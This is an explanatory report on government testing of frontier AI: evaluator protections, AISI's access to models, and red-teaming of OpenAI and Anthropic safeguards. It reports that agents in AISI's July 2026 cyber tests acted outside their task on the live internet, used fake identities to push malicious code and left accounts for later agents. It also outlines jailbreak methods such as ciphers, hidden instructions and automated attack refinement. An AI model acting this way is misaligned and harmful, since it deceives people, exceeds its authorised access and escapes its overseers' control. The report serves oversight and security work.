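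The paper also proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections. To protect against theft, for example, it recommends systems that block the export of data, logs of every session, security screening of the evaluators' staff, and a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards. Evaluators who discover a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within a set number of hours. Logins would require hardware keys and expire automatically. Developers would be responsible for all the technical measures and would share responsibility for nearly all the others with evaluators. The list has no entry for tampering, although the paper rates the kind of access that permits it as the most dangerous.

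Hurel and colleagues cover only closed models, whose weights the company keeps private. Theft of the weights matters much less once a company has published them, though an earlier leak could still put a model into circulation before anyone has finished testing it. The paper also excludes testing by government regulators. Many of its protections would work for them too, but a regulator with a legal right to access might not have to accept the contract terms the paper relies on.

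### Ways to protect a test

The simplest protection is to test on the company's premises, where the company keeps the weights, can log the testers' work and can close their accounts when they leave. METR's investigation at OpenAI and its current work inside Anthropic show that frontier companies already accept this. But the company can also watch the testers, so a government could reveal secret knowledge about weapons if its test questions contain any.

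A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can protect both sides' secrets. It is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A test could work as follows:

1. The company and the government agree on a test program.
2. The hardware issues a signed record of the program it is running, and each side checks that it is the one they agreed on.
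3. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the government sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

An enclave keeps the test questions from the company and the model weights from the government. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than exploratory work, in which testers change their methods as they go. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves but cite no frontier model test that used one.

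Testing in a classified facility brings the model to the government. Staff with security clearance run it, or connect to it, in a building approved for secret work, and can compare its answers with secret information. The company has to trust the government with its model, and few outsiders can check the results. The US government measures covered frontier models against a classified threshold, so some of its testing presumably takes place in such facilities.

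AI companies already use vetting and contracts. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, verifies security researchers' identities before giving them more permissive models, though it serves people who defend computer systems, not evaluators as such. Confidentiality terms, like those in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, give a company a remedy if someone leaks its secrets, but cannot physically prevent a leak. Terms that are too broad can also stop the public from learning about a danger.

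These measures mainly protect the company and the tester from each other. To protect other people, the tester has to control what the model can access.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise attacks. It ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

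On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet since 25 July, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

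Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This makes it hard to estimate from these figures how often a model would behave this way.

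AISI's own mistakes partly explain why the agents went beyond their task. In some runs, the instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But agents also went beyond their task in some runs with workable instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

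AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said some actions had limited effects. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet, colluded* reports that the agents' malicious code ran in at least 53 repositories on the software platform GitHub, but does not say who owned them. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

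It is unclear how well the agents understood that their targets were real. Herald Business quotes reasoning in which Mythos 5 first suspected a simulation, then decided that GitHub was probably real, and carried on. AISI could not establish exactly when the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. In October, further analyses by AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved this way far less. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised that they were being tested, XenoSpectrum reports.

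AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring of each evaluation as it runs, and reassessed its test design. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, and AISI has promised extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In July, only general security monitoring had caught the problem, and only after it happened. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned that this kind of detection "will not be enough". Removing internet access, however, makes a test less like a real attack.

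Other testers had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from outside companies' test environments, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anthropic paused external cyber tests, then resumed them on 31 August with new conditions. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must isolate their systems, keep the internet off by default and watch the models throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that they must check whether their tasks are impossible. These conditions are sensible, but they give a company a new reason to refuse a tester.

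### Liability for harm during a test

The July tests did not settle who would have had to pay for any harm they caused, because AISI found none. If the malicious code had damaged the open-source project, its maintainer could have sought compensation first from AISI, which chose the task and gave the agents internet access. British law allows people to sue government departments for negligence, and being an advisory body does not excuse AISI from responsibility for its own tests. The maintainer would have to show, among other things, that AISI had not taken reasonable care. AISI's own report would help him, because in it AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation and that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

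The developer could also be held responsible, since it trained the model and let AISI run it without classifiers. ITPro reports that Anthropic attributed its own July incidents partly to its models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". But a developer could answer that it does not sell the model in this form, and that the tester was responsible for containing it.

The liability waivers that Hurel and colleagues propose for good-faith research would not protect a tester from claims by the public. The company and the tester can agree by contract which of them pays such claims, but their contract cannot remove the rights of people who did not sign it.

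Another gap, according to the commentary in SC Media, is that testing contracts usually cover a single engagement, while the fault may lie in an environment that the tester uses for several customers. Several customers of Irregular, a private testing firm, disclosed incidents that the firm traced to the same problem in one evaluation scenario. The commentary recommends keeping a record of every evaluation's setup so that the tester can later work out which tests a fault affected. Such records would also help an injured person prove what went wrong.

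On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, the kind government testers often use. The agencies recommend that senior leaders accept the risk before a test starts, and that organisations preserve evidence of an incident and notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised.

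The practices do not cover who must pay for damage. But Frances Green, writing in the National Law Review, expects them to become the standard for judging whether an organisation acted reasonably. If she is right, a tester who ignores them will find it harder to defend against a negligence claim, at least in the United States.

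## Britain's AI Security Institute and its temporary loss of access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests American companies' models before their release, although no law requires the companies to give it access. Its access grew out of promises that a few chief executives made to a prime minister in 2023. After a slow start, the companies mostly kept those promises until September 2026, when AISI did not get access to a new Anthropic model and the press reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold others.

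### From promises to agreements

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which republishes a New York Times report. That June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. His wording left open how early the access would come and whether testers would get more access than ordinary customers.

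Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute would turn the government's Frontier AI Taskforce into a more permanent body. The following week, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, the government had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, several companies agreed to let governments evaluate their models, techUK reported.

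AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. But in April, Politico reported that several of the companies had still not given AISI access to unreleased models. AISI published its first test results in May 2024, and its *Fourth progress report* says they came from models that were already public. This is consistent with Politico's report but doesn't prove it, since AISI could have tested unreleased models and kept the results private.

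At the next summit, in Seoul that May, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks from their models. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Many of these policies name a level of dangerous ability at which the company would take extra precautions. An outside tester can measure a model against that level, but a company can publish such a policy without giving AISI access to its models.

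AISI's access now rests on separate voluntary agreements. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute, and NIST announced that the institute planned to collaborate closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback. These arrangements strengthened Britain's position at the time, but also made part of its testing dependent on its relationship with the US government.

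AISI says it also expanded its own work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. A February 2025 agreement between Britain and Anthropic had a broader purpose. The government's Sovereign AI unit negotiated it mainly to find uses for the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

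### Money, staff and legal status

AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, according to The Star. The article does not say how many years this money covers. In May 2024 AISI had just over 30 researchers. Its staff now come from the intelligence agencies, universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google.

Pay is a problem for AISI. Staff below senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. People also move between AISI and the industry, which raises questions about independence. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. He has called that choice "expensive". Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

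AISI is part of the government and has no separate legal existence. Parliament never passed an act to create it, so ministers can rename it, move it or close it on their own authority. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its emphasis and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. The government also said that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Computer Weekly quotes Kyle's assurance that its work would not change, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start.

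AISI's place in government has since become less clear. In October 2026 its website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), although the government had already closed that department. The minister for AI now works in both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business and science, and in September a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered questions about AISI's access.

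The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers, with a technical rather than regulatory role. That would make it harder for a future minister to redirect its work, but would not give AISI any new right to access companies' models.

### What the access has produced

The first joint British and American tests of unreleased models covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes published their reports on 19 November and 18 December 2024, after each model's release. The companies could act on the findings before the public used the models, but nobody outside could check whether they had. Both models are long out of date, but the tests are early public evidence that companies would give two governments access to an unreleased model at the same time.

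AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the findings. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Safeguards improved too. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

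#### Claude Mythos Preview

These figures arrived slowly and covered many models together. In April 2026 AISI responded quickly to a single model, publishing its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced it. The Star reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model.

The main test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete any of AISI's multi-step simulations.

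A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good (Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because no model had completed that range before and one success is enough to show that a model can.

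AISI also estimated how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both exceeded that trend. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but it understates what the newest ones can do, because they gain the most from more tokens. In other experiments AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens.

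Outsiders had been arguing over whether Mythos Preview was a real advance or clever marketing. AISI's results gave them figures that did not come from the company selling the model. The results also reached the government quickly, and on 15 April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, and the technology secretary cited them in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter warned that models could now do hacking work that used to need rare skills.

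#### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Later that month it published the simulations, described earlier, in which Astra attacked targets outside its task. It also used Astra and two other OpenAI models to try out a harder range, and published the results on 1 December.

AISI had spent five months building this range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. An agent starts on a machine connected to the network but has no network login. To succeed, it must recover the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the company's research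 computers. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

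The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If its 12 runs were independent, its true success rate is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes runs it did not complete, so its success rate across all attempts could be lower.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains why Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended real network. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an attack and respond. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's setup also let an agent disguise its connections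 as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other features of the test may have held the models back. AISI says better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. The test therefore gives good evidence of a jump in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models, which faced the same challenge, but much weaker evidence about how many real companies such a model could break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC still advised British organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

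### The loss and return of access in 2026

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours of the US export order of 12 June 2026 because it could not reliably check users' nationality, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Four days later, while the models were still off, a British minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had been one of only a few organisations with access to both before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By late July, after the order had ended, AISI was testing Mythos 5 again.

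According to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. AISI did not get the model. This was the first time it had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times broke the story about a week later, citing a British government source who said some officials suspected that the US had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but had no confirmation. Anthropic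 declined to comment. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models in future.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that he added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. His account does not establish whether Anthropic or the White House decided to restrict Mythos 5.1.

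On 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, both anonymous. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

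The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This makes the report more credible, though this official was also unnamed. Publicly, the government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety.

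The American official told Politico that holding models back had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to get it before release, in which case the policy would only have delayed British testing. The policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

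News reports also differed on how strong the policy was. Politico and Bloomberg described a request, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called it a ban. A request has no legal force, but the distinction may not have mattered much to the companies. As enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* points out, they had to choose between withholding models from AISI and annoying the White House. One of them had lost the use of its best models in June because of an American export order.

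The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, and that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He partly credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports.

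Narayan chose the word "retain" carefully. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The Google model he named is also weak evidence of a reversal, because Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list every model that AISI was testing, so his speech does not settle whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By then, at least, OpenAI was again giving AISI unreleased models.

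The only confirmed loss is therefore Mythos 5.1, an important model. AISI may also have missed the three models released on 22 September, but it could test those afterwards as an ordinary customer. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved American organisations. AISI does not seem to have caused the loss or been able to prevent it. Britain regained access through ministers and the King, which suggests that AISI's technical reputation was not enough by itself, though it may well have strengthened their case.

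### Influence without the power to give orders

AISI's most direct influence is on the companies. A New York Times reporter watched four of its experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team had recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says the companies try to fix such problems and report back. AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards followed the same pattern.

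*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release, citing the government's own annual report. That count does not show how many of the flaws the companies fixed. Still, companies have a practical reason to keep giving AISI access to their models, because it offers skilled testing for dangers they cannot easily assess themselves.

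There is less evidence that AISI affects decisions about release. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI said the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests than the version AISI tested, and that it had added extra vetting for users who want broader access. AISI's findings may have contributed to those measures, but OpenAI did not say so in its statement as reported by TRT Haber.

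AISI's influence is easier to see within the British government. Ministers used its Mythos results to warn businesses, and the NCSC used the Zero Energy results to revise its advice. Burnham received the Zero Energy findings before he said publicly, on 30 November, that the time had come to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. These decisions concerned how Britain should prepare for powerful models and placed no duty on the companies that make them.

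AISI also has influence through other governments and testers. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI publishes its testing software for anyone to use, and in June 2026 it released a guide that it hopes will help other organisations build "their own AISI". The government bodies also compare methods through an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026. In May, The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering rules, similar in some ways to Britain's approach, for vetting models.

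Much of this work could continue without access to unreleased models. AISI could test models with published weights, and it has found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it lost all early access, it could probably still learn roughly what the best models could do in cyberattacks, but about half a year late. It also could not find flaws in a company's safeguards before the public did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should now show its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies, which seems sensible after September.

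Even when companies cooperate fully, AISI has limited information about their models. Its researchers are not told how companies train their leading models, The Star reports, so they may find a dangerous behaviour without being able to trace its cause. Outsiders see only part of AISI's work, because it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

Parliament has also had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and work. AISI took almost two months to respond, then offered a date when members would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. Such meetings are one of the few outside checks on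 AISI, which Parliament did not create and which withholds so much information.

AISI has not asked for the power to give orders. On 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech, it published a paper on the technical practices it thinks frontier companies most urgently need (covered in Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). It wants to develop these practices with industry and others, and does not seek to make them mandatory. Some British politicians want stricter rules for American developers. Narayan told companies in his speech not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but neither he nor AISI has the power to stop a company that ignores this advice.

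## The 2025 government tests of ChatGPT agent and Claude's safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how government testers from AISI and CAISI had attacked their products and what the companies had changed in response. Neither body could order the companies to fix anything. The accounts are the clearest public evidence that an advisory body's findings can change an AI product, although the companies chose what to include.

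### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and use accounts that its user had connected, such as Google Drive. It needed safeguards against outsiders who might take control of it and use it against its user, and against users who might ask it for help with a biological weapon. CAISI's best-documented work was on the first problem, and AISI's was on the second.

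CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped its team learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

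This is the only repair time in either company's account. The repair was fast, but people were already using the product, so the flaws had put them at risk until CAISI found them. OpenAI does not say how long that was, or how many attempts the 50% figure is based on.

AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI had built the protections in layers:

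1. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.
2. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology.
3. A second AI model, the monitor, read those conversations and decided whether to block the answer.
4. Staff and automated systems looked for users to ban.

AISI searched for universal jailbreaks. The most precise count is in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product, which reports that AISI found seven over four rounds of attack and repair. AISI started on an older model, o3, with earlier protections, and OpenAI later reproduced all seven attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them all but had not yet sent AISI the updated system for further testing. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

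By September, OpenAI had received "more than a dozen" detailed vulnerability reports. Some led it to change the product, including settings that had let harmful material in or out unchecked. Others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its filters further. OpenAI wrote that it had "triaged" the reports, meaning it had assessed them and decided what to do, but not necessarily fixed every flaw. It did not say whether the reports included the seven earlier attacks, so adding the two figures could count some attacks twice.

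At least one repair took longer. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5 system card that AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's training to refuse. The monitor flagged the results of most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI wrote only that it "is being patched". OpenAI was apparently willing to release GPT-5 before fixing this known gap. It argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off many warnings and been banned, which is a reasonable point, since OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI's testers.

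### Claude's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with both organizations and contains almost no numbers. Most of it concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI attacked several early versions of these filters before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they kept testing after release. The teams were in touch every day at the busiest times.

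Both companies gave the testers far more than a customer would get:

| | AISI at OpenAI | AISI and CAISI at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes, in several versions |
| Versions of the model | Helpful-only versions; some protections switched off for particular tests | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Policy on biological misuse, details of safeguard design | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, detailed content rules |
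| Monitoring data | The monitor's chain of thought | The classifiers' scores |
| Account bans | Switched off | Not stated |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement accompanying the two posts, confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

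Anthropic reports that the testers got past early classifiers with hidden instructions, a weakness it says it has patched. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and, separately, with methods tailored to Anthropic's defences, and the company improved its detection of both. The institutes then built a system that refines attacks automatically. Shortly before Anthropic published its post, they used this system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when the post appeared.

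The remaining finding, a universal jailbreak that the classifiers could not detect, had the largest effect. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This change probably took the most effort of any in either company's account, so it is the best evidence that a company took the institutes' work seriously. But Anthropic does not say which institute found the jailbreak, how many flaws the testers found in total, or how long the restructuring or any other repair took.

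### How much the tests contributed

The companies might have found the same flaws without any government help. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns. The GPT-5 system card allows a rough comparison between AISI and some of the other testers:

- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours on the model. It found one possible way past the monitoring, but the attack made the model's answers much worse.
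- Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Three of these produced information that OpenAI considered useful for developing a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three.
- Participants on Gray Swan, a platform for testing AI security, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI checked 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors.

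Of these groups, only AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer without making the answers much worse. This suggests OpenAI learned something from AISI that it would not have learned from the others. AISI's staff were not necessarily more skilled, because they also had months to work and could read the monitor's reasoning. The contrast was weaker for ChatGPT agent, where 16 outside biosafety specialists produced 16 submissions that exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI patched the weaknesses behind some of these and decided on review that the others contained permitted material.

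It is harder to tell how much safer the products became. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought the full set of protections had become substantially stronger, but AISI's own statement that day did not include this judgement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides better evidence. It records that the time its testers needed to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse rose from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart. The testers broke the older model's safeguards using a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new jailbreak for the newer one.

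AISI did not name the two models, and it attributed the progress to extra layers of protection and faster repairs at several companies. The result therefore cannot show how much AISI's advice contributed. But AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards in areas other than biology, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. An institute that can only advise will therefore probably achieve most at companies that already want to improve.

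Outsiders can't work out what share of the government's findings the companies fixed. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, gave only a rough total of "dozens" from biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, without dividing it by company. CAISI published even less. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the centre's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. A company that fixed 12 of 40 reported problems could have published much the same post as one that fixed 12 of 12.

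The companies, like the institutes, had a reason to describe the work as a success. Even so, OpenAI disclosed an attack on a live product that worked half the time and a jailbreak that got past all its defences, and it had little reason to invent either. The accounts are good evidence that companies fix some of what government testers find, sometimes very quickly. They are much weaker evidence about how many flaws are left, since patching seven known attacks does not show how hard it would be to find another.

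### Whether a finding has changed a release

A company that readily accepts advice to fix a flaw may still reject advice to postpone a release. A fix takes some engineers' time, while a delay can reduce the company's sales and give its rivals a lead.

In the published accounts of the best-known delays, no company cites an AISI or CAISI finding as its reason for delaying, restricting or cancelling a release. A less publicised case may exist, particularly among the staged releases of 2026.

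In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were published. He did not mention a government finding.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. AISI had seen an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, attack targets outside its task in simulations, so its work may have influenced OpenAI's standards. But the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays new AI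 model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. Neither report mentions AISI or CAISI.

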